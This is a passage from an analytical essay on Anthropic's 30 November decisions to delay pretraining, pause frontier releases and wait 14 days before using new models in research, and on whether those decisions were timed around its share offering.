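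The essay conflicts more seriously with the business plan. Amodei wrote that companies should pursue AI that improves itself "very carefully, if at all". A month later, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might lose to its rivals without such AI. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit evaluators regardless, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

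### The decisions of 30 November

Anthropic slowed one part of its work on its own, and announced this 12 days after setting the price of its shares. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed legislation and announced several decisions about Anthropic. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

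The third decision was an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees from model development to safety and security work in recent months. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow.

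In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei attributed the pretraining delay to a new standard: Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft before training the next generation. No safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

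Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, expected less from the six-week training delay. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 5–7% of its length, though they thought this slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later training run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

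The 14-day wait could have a larger effect. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. The model's developers favour a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China.

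The two judgements of the training delay are compatible. A company can lose customers during a six-week delay if a rival releases a better model, even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous.

The pause on general releases is harder to assess. It came three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and applied only to new models. A sceptic could ask why filters that needed improvement on 30 November were good enough on 9 November. Stronger models need stronger filters, so Anthropic could consistently have judged its existing filters adequate for version 5.2 but not for its successor. It would be more damaging if the company already knew in early November that it wanted better filters and released Fable 5.2 first, but no evidence of this has appeared.

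The pause may also have done Anthropic little commercial harm at first. Its top models had come out 65 days apart on average, so the next Fable would be due around 13 January. A new Opus would have been due sooner, around 21 November, so the pause may already have delayed it if Anthropic counts Opus as a frontier model.

### Whether Anthropic waited for the money

The order of events suggests that Anthropic released its best product before the share sale and became more cautious once it had the money. Announcing a delay during the roadshow might have lowered the offering price, and each 10% reduction would have cost the company billions of dollars. By 30 November, bad news could no longer reduce the proceeds.

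Anthropic could afford caution before the listing, because it had far more cash and credit than it needed to survive a six-week delay. The commercial pressure continued afterwards, since Anthropic still had about $900 billion of commitments to pay for and the founders still held most of their shares. A company that cared only about money would have had little reason to delay its next model in November either.

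Anthropic had also taken some cautious steps before it sold any shares. It committed to outside evaluators in September, withheld training in some research skills from version 5.2, and started moving technical staff to safety work. Amodei wrote that the company had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted only part of this, arguing that Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has less choice than it seems.

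Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the delay. At the offering price, 7% of the company's fully diluted value is a little over $100 billion. If investors welcomed the delay, Anthropic might have been able to announce it before the listing without hurting the offering, though it could not have known this beforehand.

The rise in the share price is an imperfect measure of investors' opinion of the delay. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, too short a time to learn how they normally moved with the market. Unconfirmed rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, which could have moved the price in either direction. Some investors may have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be.

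The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seemed to. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third said the transfer of researchers would be a large sacrifice to make just for a good impression, but also thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic risked losing less ground than Amodei's description of the race implies.

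Pressure from people other than investors could also explain the decisions. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Days before the shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading. A new Congress more likely to regulate AI was due to take office in January. Anthropic needed to keep its researchers and wanted to influence the new laws, and a visible act of restraint could help it do both.

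The date of the decision would be better evidence than the date of the announcement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the higher standard and had moved pretraining "from November to January". If the run was due to begin early in November, the company may have decided to delay it before it priced the shares, and perhaps before it launched Fable 5.2. In that case, concern for the offering price would not have prevented the decision, although investors would have bought their shares without knowing about it. If Anthropic decided after 18 November, there would be much more reason to suspect that it waited for the money.

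Anthropic will face a harder test in January. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is shorter than the usual gap between Anthropic's top models, but a longer delay would be more likely to leave it without a new model while its competitors released theirs.
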